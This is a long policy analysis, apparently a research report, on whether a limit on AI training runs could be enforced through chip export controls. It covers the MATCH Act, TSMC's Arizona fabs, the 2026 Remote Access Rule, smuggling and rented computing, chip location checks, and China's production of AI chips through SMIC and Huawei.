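Congress is close to setting a deadline for allied governments to control chipmaking equipment as strictly as the United States does. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would require US agencies to press allies to adopt such controls and, if an ally missed the deadline, to impose them on its companies directly.

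The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) gave allies 150 days to adopt rules matching those of the US. If an ally did not, agencies would claim US jurisdiction over its machines, restrict the use of essential American components, or both. The ally could get these controls lifted by adopting matching rules later, but they would return if it weakened those rules. The text exempted existing foreign-owned factories in China, and the act would expire after five years.

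Lawmakers have since changed the bill. According to Amuse on X, the later House text allows 240 days, while the Senate version keeps 150 and lets officials add up to 90. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that companies such as ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines, work that an earlier version banned outright.

By 4 December 2026, House and Senate leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. It had not yet become law.

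The Dutch government considers such reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament "We will not simply be told what to do" and said his government would ask Washington not to enforce the act. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

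In a similar dispute in 1982, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk expects less resistance to the equipment controls. The United States has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and both already accept its authority in some smuggling cases. The controls also threaten the profits of particular companies, whereas European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security.

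That last difference might disappear under a pause, because a government that considers a national AI industry essential could resist a limit on it much as Europe defended the pipeline.

### What production in Arizona would change

TSMC's site in Phoenix is growing quickly, but only one factory there is producing chips in volume.

- The first has made chips with TSMC's 4-nanometre process since late 2024.
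- The second is installing machines and should begin volume production at 3 nanometres in the third quarter of 2027, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*.
- The third should receive its first machines in September 2027, as Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports. TSMC aims for volume production there by the end of the decade, using its 2-nanometre process and a more advanced one.
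- Work on the fourth began in 2026, and TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December.

The full plan is for ten chip factories and two packaging plants. At the December ceremony, Apple's Tim Cook said the site would make more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, and AMD's Lisa Su said her company had shipped millions of server processors made there. Trading Center points out that chips differ in size, so readers cannot tell from these numbers how much of the factory's capacity each customer uses. The numbers also do not include Arizona's share of TSMC's production.

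That share must still be small, because SemiAnalysis puts over 90% of TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, along with over 90% of the world's capacity for advanced chips. TSMC could process more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025. On these figures, its plants in Arizona, Washington state, Japan and China together could process fewer than about 1.7 million a year.

A forbidden training run would need chips from very few wafers. An H100 processor measures about eight square centimetres, so roughly 60 fit on a 12-inch wafer. If a third were faulty, the 32,000 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 800 wafers. TSMC can process that many every half hour, counting wafers for every kind of chip. A pause would therefore need control over almost all advanced chip production. Making a large share of chips in Arizona would not help if another country's factories could supply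 the developers who refused to stop.

In Arizona, inspectors could count the wafers and follow them out of the factory under American law, and no foreign government could expel them. But Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports that TSMC still does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so inspectors would have to follow even Arizona's chips to Taiwan. TSMC hopes to open a packaging plant in Arizona before 2029, according to SemiMedia's *TSMC targets 2029 advanced packaging plant in Arizona to support AI demand* (2026). Meanwhile, it is turning Taibao, in southern Taiwan, into one of the world's largest packaging bases. Intel could package some chips in the United States sooner if customers chose it.

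American officials expect much more from Arizona. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in December that less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips used in the United States had been made there, and that the share would rise to 40% and then 50%. Those are shares of American demand, but the chips that matter most for extending a pause abroad are the ones foreign developers buy, which could still come from Taiwan. Arizona's share of TSMC's capacity is a more useful measure. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected the site to have about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below once complete. TSMC has since enlarged its plan for the site.

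Even the finished site would depend on other governments. Its lithography machines would need Dutch parts, and most of the memory for its AI chips would probably still come from South Korea. The US government can hold up parts for the Netherlands, and a Dutch government that opposed American policy could do the same to Phoenix.

### What a blockade of Taiwan would do to a pause

If China blockaded Taiwan, most of the world's new AI chips would stop arriving, including those made in Arizona that needed packaging in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel, the only other makers of leading-edge chips, could replace only a small part of them.

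Developers could keep training on the chips they had, so this would not amount to a pause. But the US would lose much of its leverage abroad. It could no longer offer new chips to countries that cooperated, and refusing them to others would have little effect when hardly anyone could get them. Chinese factories would keep producing, and their chips, though weaker, would make up a larger share of the new supply.

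Capturing TSMC's factories would be less useful to China than their importance suggests. The factories need foreign parts and maintenance, which the Netherlands, Japan and the United States could withhold. China would also need the engineers. SemiAnalysis reports that 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, but they might flee or refuse to cooperate.

More factories in Arizona would reduce the damage from a blockade, but slowly. Extra wafers from Phoenix would be of limited use in a crisis until the United States can also package the chips.

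### Would allies limit their own developers?

The Netherlands and Japan have been willing to restrict what their companies sell to China, at some cost and usually later than Washington wanted. Neither has had to accept an American limit on its own AI development. Even the AI Diffusion Rule would not have tested whether they would accept one, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were all among the 18 countries it favoured.

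A pause would require more of them. Taiwan and South Korea would have to withhold chips and memory from friendly customers who refused to comply, and all four would have to stop their own developers from training above the limit. They might agree more readily than they do to controls on China, since the United States would be stopping its own companies too and the rule would treat every country alike. But they might also suspect that Washington wanted a pause to preserve American companies' lead.

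The best evidence would come from asking an allied government to pass a training limit that binds its own companies and to let inspectors track the chips or memory made on its territory. If the governments with the key factories agreed, Washington would have little need to extend its own law to cover them. If they refused even after American developers had stopped, Washington could still withhold Nvidia's chips and American tools, but it would be putting pressure on the countries it needs to make the next chips.

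## Whether the rules can be enforced on smuggled chips and rented computing

A company barred from having AI chips can get them from a buyer in a permitted country who smuggles them, or it can rent the chips' computing power over the internet from a data centre in that country. Smuggling was already plainly illegal, but BIS did not issue a rule specifically for rental until the Remote Access Rule of November 2026.

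Smuggled chips and rented computing matter more for a pause than for the contest with China, because China needs many chips to keep up with the United States, while a developer that defied a pause would need only enough for one forbidden training run.

### How much gets through

Smugglers list one company as the buyer on the export papers and pass the chips to another. Even a seller that checks the first buyer thoroughly may know nothing about the next one.

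The best-known case involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by Hindustan Times, that Megaspeed had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of top Nvidia chips to go to China. Jensen Huang also lost his job at Nvidia for a few weeks over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

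The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported that in mid-November the US government wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. A listing would not affect chips that have already reached China.

If "billions of dollars" means $2 billion, it would buy roughly 64,000 H100-equivalents. This assumes a price of about $31,000 each, since Scher and colleagues valued 16 of them at about $500,000 in 2025. The number would be lower if the total included servers and a smuggler's mark-up, and higher if "billions" meant five or ten. The estimate also rests on unnamed sources. That many chips would be only about 0.3% of the H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but enough for two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time.

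Industry insiders told the Journal that China has several large clusters of smuggled hardware, some with Blackwell chips, but far from enough to meet Chinese demand for training. The shortage suggests the United States can stay ahead, but it gives much less assurance that a pause could stop every large training run.

Rented computing is easier to detect than smuggled chips, because the data centres operate openly. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China, according to a legal commentary in National Law Review (2026). By its account, this was largely due to data centres that serve Chinese customers, and some of the chips probably went on to China. Import figures alone do not show which chips serve Chinese customers from these data centres, which went on to China and which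 met ordinary demand.

Another rough estimate is possible for Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. According to a person familiar with the company's operations cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between Moonshot's major releases from roughly six months to more than a year. If that time depended only on computing, data centres abroad would be supplying at least half of the computing Moonshot uses to develop its models. But this is one person's view of one company, and the company is probably not typical. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do.

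### What the Remote Access Rule requires

The rule is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026, while the public could comment until 19 January. The press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads that as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing it. The text of the rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "super intelligence" throughout as the official name for AI in general, not for AI that surpasses humans.

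The main provision is an end-use control in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power). These customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

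An operator also cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. BIS adds up the computing in "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources and workloads as one system, even if only software connects them. The definition fits an operator that pools its own sites. It is less clear whether it covers a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of five rival operators and connects them with its own software. Each operator could truthfully say that it was below the threshold and did not know about the others.

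Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the licence requirement can also apply when a data centre rents to a middleman, such as a Thai company that is training a model for a Chinese one. The operator may therefore have to find out about its customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that existing contracts may not provide that information.

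The control depends on what the seller knows, so BIS has made ignorance harder to claim. A seller has to collect the data centre's records of the checks it runs on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each one. If the data centre refuses or cannot supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives Nvidia and the server makers a strong reason to do some of BIS's checking. But a data centre could still deceive an honest seller with false answers and plausible documents.

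A data centre also needs a licence if it begins to serve restricted customers above the threshold after the chips are delivered. This requirement rests on BIS's disputed theory that a new use is a "transfer". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it binds whoever possesses the chips, even someone who had no part in the original sale. WilmerHale adds that American ownership does not exempt data centres abroad.

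A single exemption lets an operator provide computing solely for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content on shopping sites and social media, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The same chips can train a language model, so BIS would have to check that nobody uses them for anything but recommender systems.

BIS will decide on licences case by case, which Legal 500 takes to mean that it is open to granting them. The rule does not list the factors BIS will consider. Data centres already serving restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. According to VOA, BIS confirmed the deadline of 17 February 2027 in guidance on 1 December. Data centres that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions", so the stated penalty is losing access to chips they have not yet bought. It is still unclear what happens to an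 operator that applies in time but is refused or gets no answer.

#### Five more countries

BIS also now requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the local buyer is, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. These reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the final destination, according to a separate article in National Law Review (2026).

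For a pause, those reports might be more useful than the licences. They would give officials an ongoing record of where new American-owned chips went in five countries, but only for shipments that companies declared. The exemption would have to end, because a pause has to bind American companies before anyone else.

A developer that planned to train in the United Arab Emirates during a pause would start with looser export rules than one in Singapore. Most shipments to the UAE need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve them, and recipients on a list of approved companies don't need one.

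#### Duties on chip factories

A Chinese company might also design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it. Factories and packaging companies already had to presume, unless they could show otherwise, that certain advanced processors were AI chips for data centres, which need a licence for many destinations. The November rule removes two of the ways to show otherwise if the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent company is in China, one of the five added countries or certain other places.

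BIS also requires a licence for such chips, whatever their destination, if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Designers headquartered outside a list of favoured countries cannot qualify as authorized, and Holland & Knight singles out Israel as a country whose designers could face immediate disruption. This part of the rule would transfer well to a pause because few factories can make these chips and the check takes place before the chip exists.

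### What 12 million TPP means for training

A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 15,832 TPP. Exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each holding 72 B200s, would also exceed it.

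Running at 40% of their rated speed for 90 days, chips with a combined 12 million TPP perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Amount of computing | H100s | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored allowance of Scher and colleagues | 16 | 5 × 10²² |
| Ban threshold of Scher and colleagues | 320 | 10²⁴ |
| Remote Access Rule | about 750 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Sanders–Casar threshold | 3,200 | 10²⁵ |
| Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 10²⁶ |

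A Chinese developer can stay just below BIS's threshold and still exceed the limit in the MIRI draft after 39 days. It could match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take almost 11 years. So BIS's rule is strict enough to support a pause with a high limit, if operators obey it, but too loose for the pause MIRI wants.

The AI Diffusion Rule's licence-free limit of about 1,700 H100s a year was more than twice the new threshold. But that limit applied to shipments, whereas the new threshold applies to the computing a data centre provides to restricted customers, regardless of how it got the chips.

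A threshold in TPP also measures speed, while a limit on training compute measures total work. Under the rule, 700 H100s remain lawful however long they run. To enforce a pause, officials would have to know how long a developer had been using the chips and for what, but BIS mainly asks operators who their customers are. Officials would also have to ask about customers of every nationality and about operators that train their own models.

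Finally, the rule covers only foreign data centres. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia falls outside section 744.24 because the chips have not left the country. Congress could easily cover such rentals in a law on domestic training, but until it did, developers from restricted countries might find it simplest to rent in the United States.

### Was renting to Chinese companies already illegal?

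Since November 2023, companies have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. In the preamble to the Remote Access Rule, BIS says this control "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where the Chinese company receives the chips. On BIS's reading, it also applies when a Chinese company pays for the chips or remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's computing. BIS advises anyone who broke the requirement to report themselves.

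The 2023 control and the new one can lead to different results. If a Malaysian data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese developer, only the 2023 control applies, because the rented chips are 60% of the total but below 12 million TPP. If a data centre with 100,000 H100s rents 10,000 to a Chinese developer, only the new control applies.

A good deal of evidence counts against BIS's account of the past. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2023 rule did not expressly mention rental. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act is also hard to explain if it already had the power the bill would give it.

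BIS's guidance before November was also less direct. In May 2025, Mondaq reports, BIS called supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies a red flag, which is a reason to investigate but not a ban. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued further guidance that, according to Crowell & Moring (2026), confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide.

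BIS's best argument is the wording. If an operator buys 10,000 chips because one Chinese customer has agreed to rent them all, it is natural to say the operator bought them for that customer. The argument is weaker if the operator bought chips for the general market and later found that one Chinese customer was using 51% of them. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", which seems fair.

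Besides leading to fines, the dispute could make a pause harder to enforce, because the US government would need foreign operators to report who was training which models. An operator that followed BIS's published advice for years, then learned that BIS thought it had broken the law, has a reason to disclose as little as possible.

### The first weeks

News reports suggest that the rule has already made training harder for some Chinese companies. The reports all date from the second half of November or early December 2026, and their most specific claims come from unnamed people.

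- **Zhipu.** Its GLM-5.5 model, due in November, was behind schedule, according to a Reuters report of 26 November that VOA relays. One source said the new restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.
- **Moonshot.** The warning about slower releases describes what would happen if it lost all overseas computing. VOA does not report that this has happened.
- **ByteDance.** Bankers were reassessing plans to finance Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, would use to serve ByteDance, according to one person who spoke to the Journal. Aolani said it was working to stay compliant.

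The financing story is the most convincing, because a bank can react to a rule on the day it appears. The rule came into force only on 19 November and gave existing operators until February, so it can hardly explain why a Zhipu model due that month was already late. Some operators may have cut customers off early, but engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that computing shortages had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year, well before the rule.

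American developers were also trying to stop Chinese companies from training on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these efforts were likely to affect interim releases sooner, while the loss of rented computing would mainly hurt the large first stage of training that a new flagship model needs. If he is right, the clearest evidence of whether the rule works will be which flagship models Chinese developers release in 2027 and how good they are, although any trained on Huawei chips would be little evidence either way.

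Daniel Nishball of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most remote access by Chinese laboratories. Insiders told the Journal that some companies were already trying to get access to American and European data centres through local firms with no obvious Chinese ties, though they thought this risky and doubted that clusters large enough to train new models would be easy to find. Scale seems to be the rule's main advantage, because a front company would find it harder to locate 30,000 spare chips than to hide its owner.

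### Checking a chip's location

Customer records are reliable only if customers answer honestly. A chip that could prove its approximate location would give BIS evidence that did not come from the customer.

The simplest method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in China, because southern China is some 2,500 kilometres away and a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

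A slow reply proves much less, because busy networks cause delays. No reply might mean that someone has smuggled the chip, or that its owner has unplugged it or keeps it offline for security. Officials would still learn which chips to ask about, which is more than they know now. At present, a seller may have no sign of a problem until a chip turns up in the wrong country.

A basic location check looks feasible soon. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already carry unique keys that can prove their identity, so the remaining work is mostly to write software, set up a network of trusted servers and get the owner's agreement to run the checks. It is much less certain how well the check would withstand a determined opponent. Someone who extracted a chip's key could leave a small device near a trusted server to answer in the chip's place.

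The Chip Security bill, one of the three that Amodei wants Congress to pass, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The version introduced in 2025 would also require exporters to tell BIS when they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorized location or tampered with.

Location checks would do nothing about rental, because a chip in Malaysia rented to a Chinese developer is where the paperwork says it is. The checks would also not reveal what a chip is being used for, so a developer could carry out a forbidden training run in a registered building with every chip passing the location check.

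More ambitious designs would come closer to enforcing a pause. A chip could keep a tamper-resistant record of its work, so an inspector could later estimate how much training it had done. It could limit the number of other chips it connects to at high speed, which would make large training runs impractical without affecting small jobs. Or it could stop working unless its licence was renewed every few months. These designs are much less mature than location checks. They would probably require hardware changes, and engineers would have to show that an owner with full physical access could not defeat them.

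If Washington can switch off a chip remotely, a hacker might be able to as well, and a foreign hospital or defence ministry could reasonably refuse to depend on it. If buyers then turned to Chinese chips without such controls, the United States would lose the leverage it had hoped to strengthen. An international agreement in which several governments shared control of the licences might reassure buyers, but a purely American system probably would not.

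### Chips that are already installed

New hardware features would also arrive too late for the chips now in use. Manufacturers can add location checks to some older models through a software update, but the owner has to install it, and a smuggler or a developer that meant to defy a pause would refuse to.

The chips keep working whatever penalties BIS imposes. An H100 needs electricity, cooling and occasional repairs, but it can run without continuing permission from Nvidia. Only the local government can lawfully seize a chip abroad or cut its power.

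Washington is therefore trying to pressure host governments. Besides the threat of import restrictions, BIS says countries that tolerate evasion of the Remote Access Rule may face new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Some governments may help for reasons of their own. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

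Power records are harder to falsify than a customer list. If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server, network and cooling, then a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 32,000 of them needs around 45 megawatts, as much as a small town. A host government could start looking for such a run with its electricity companies. The 750 H100s at BIS's threshold need only about one megawatt, and the 320 that would reach MIRI's limit in 90 days need less than half of that. An illegal cluster of either size would look like any other server room in the power records, so inspectors would have to find it some other way.

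## How soon China could train frontier models on its own chips

Even if officials stopped all chip smuggling and rental, Chinese developers could still use chips made in China. Huawei probably makes enough already for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, although no developer has yet shown that it can train a frontier model entirely on Huawei chips. Matching the largest American runs is much harder and looks unlikely before 2030. But a pause with a fixed limit on training compute has to prevent the 10²⁶ run too, however far ahead American companies are.

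### How SMIC prints fine circuits without EUV

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes its most advanced chips with DUV ones. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, against 13.5 for EUV, and a single exposure cannot print lines much closer together than about 80 nanometres. Some features on SMIC's newest chips are only 32 nanometres apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, and worked out how SMIC does it:

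1. The machine prints lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. The factory coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except along the sides of the lines, and then removes the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, and the walls are 64 nanometres apart.
3. The factory repeats the coating and etching with the walls in place of the lines, which brings the spacing down to 32 nanometres.

SMIC calls this process N+3. It fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, an older process that does use EUV. Nvidia's newest chips use a TSMC process with about twice that density.

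Each extra step takes time and adds another chance of a defect. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as much lithography time per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. In 2026 it cited estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is as low as 20%.

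Newer yield estimates are no better. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a September 2026 estimate by the Center for a New American Security that SMIC's yield at 7 nanometres is 26%, compared with 90% at TSMC. TrendForce puts yields for N+3 and its planned successor at around 20%, which is why many Chinese chip designers still use the older and more reliable N+2.

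A yield figure is hard to interpret without the chip's size, because larger chips are more likely to contain a fault. If faults occur at random, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of faults per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same fault rate, 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work. The yield would be 18% for the pieces of silicon in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, which are about 665 square millimetres each. It would be 35% for the 400-square-millimetre pieces in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller size to raise the yield.

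If SMIC's wafers cost 40 to 50% more than TSMC's and its yield is 20% compared with TSMC's 90%, each working chip costs six to seven times as much to fabricate. That might bankrupt a phone company, but a government that wanted a few large training runs could afford it.

SMIC's output is also uncertain. According to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI*, Morgan Stanley put Chinese production at 12 nanometres and below at 8,000 wafers a month in 2025. It expects 20,000 in 2027 and 50,000 in 2030, with yields improving to about 50%. Tom's Hardware reports a much higher target of 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres after a two-year expansion, and half a million by 2030.

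Even the lowest of these figures is enough for a forbidden training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 64,000 Ascend 950s, since each has roughly half the computing power of an H100. At a 20% yield, making that many Ascends takes about 4,500 wafers, or a little over two weeks of China's 2025 output.

China has bought the machines to expand its chipmaking. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* says China imported about 90 immersion DUV systems, the most capable kind, in each of 2024 and 2025. If it kept buying at that rate, it could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. Expertise is also spreading beyond SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government made SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong. Hua Hong has reportedly started 7-nanometre production, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly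 starts 7nm production*. US rules that target only SMIC would now miss part of the industry.

Replacing the imported machines will take longer. China's own lithography tools can pattern 28-nanometre chips in a single pass, and SMIC has been testing one to make 7-nanometre chips with repeated patterning. In May 2026 Chinese industry figures said the next three to five years would show whether domestic chipmaking tools could work reliably in volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*.

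EUV is further off. According to the website *Intelligence Portal*, Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen and expected its first working chips between 2028 and 2030. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV to make a difference until after 2030. A working chip would show that the machine can print, but not that it can run day and night for years, as a factory requires.

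### Memory is the tighter limit

China makes far too little HBM for its AI processors. Its largest memory maker, CXMT, has begun producing HBM3, which South Korean companies first shipped in 2022. Only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 is usable, according to *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, an Economist article in the Hindustan Times.

Huawei has relied on foreign parts to fill the gap. In 2024 it obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, and Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before American controls took effect. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

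Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips that year:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with slower, more ordinary memory in place of HBM
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM

The smuggling estimates are speculative, as Epoch AI acknowledges. But if the list is roughly right, fewer than one in six of Huawei's chips uses Chinese HBM. The 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's 2026 chips, is poorly suited to training because Huawei designed it for reading users' prompts, a part of inference that does not need such fast memory.

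Chinese HBM should become much less scarce. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to use 100,000 wafers a month to make HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Smuggling on a similar scale is hard to imagine, because smugglers would need to smuggle more than $40 billion worth of HBM to bring in ten times what Chinese factories will supply to Huawei in 2028.

### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

The Ascend 950DT performs about half as many operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend at 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. The B300's memory is only twice as fast as the Ascend's, and Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, compared with $40,000 for a B300.

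Huawei has announced a new generation of AI chips for each of the next few years. It brought the Ascend 960DT, the training version of its next chip, forward by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to get around SMIC's limits, but its AI chips will not use that technique until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips two years earlier, made with a much finer process.

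Multiplying speed by the number of chips gives Epoch AI's estimates of yearly output in H100-equivalents:

| Year | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese HBM | just under 1 million | nearly 100 million |
| 2030, if Chinese HBM grows very fast | 12 to 18 million | no estimate |

The Council on Foreign Relations similarly estimates that Huawei's output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

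The supply is ample for a single forbidden run, though. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's 2026 output of 750,000 chips with HBM has a combined rated speed equal to about 500,000 H100s. If poor software limited developers to 20% of that speed, half the share that is reasonable for an H100, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 64,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's output for the year could support seven such runs at once.

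If the largest frontier training run of mid-2026 used 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, repeating it in 90 days at 20% utilization would take 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Huawei will make in 2026.

### Large clusters and their power use

A developer can make up for weak chips by using more of them, provided the chips can exchange data fast enough. Nvidia puts 72 chips in a rack, where each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Data leaving the rack travels at about a ninth of that speed, so engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside it.

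Huawei links chips in much larger groups. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips at full speed, and a newer system due in late 2026 will connect 8,192. At that size Huawei can't give every pair of chips a fast connection. Neighbouring chips exchange data quickly, but data sent between distant chips passes through shared links that can get congested. TrendForce reports that Huawei also plans to join these systems into clusters of more than 500,000 chips, and later more than a million.

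How well this works depends on the software and the model. Some models consist of many specialised parts and suit a large system because engineers can spread the parts over many chips. Other models would spend much of their time waiting for data. Larger systems also break down more often because they have more chips and cables. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders need to judge its largest systems.

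Training on Ascend chips would take a lot of electricity. If an Ascend 950 and its share of the equipment draw about as much power as an H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 90 megawatts, compared with 45 on H100s. At half the usual utilisation, it needs 180.

China can probably supply the extra power. Heffernan says China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and he estimates that all the Huawei chips made since the start of that year can use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity. But under an agreement with inspections, the extra power use would make a forbidden training run on Huawei chips easier to find.

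### Has anyone trained a frontier model on Ascend chips?

Large-scale training demands more from hardware than inference does. Thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks, and one faulty chip or bad connection can interrupt all of them. Huawei's software, CANN, is also much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

DeepSeek previously tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

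China has made some progress since then. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, and Huawei said DeepSeek had used its chips for some of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. In June, a Huawei-led team claimed that it had post-trained V4's largest version, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the claim to the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in promoting a local company.

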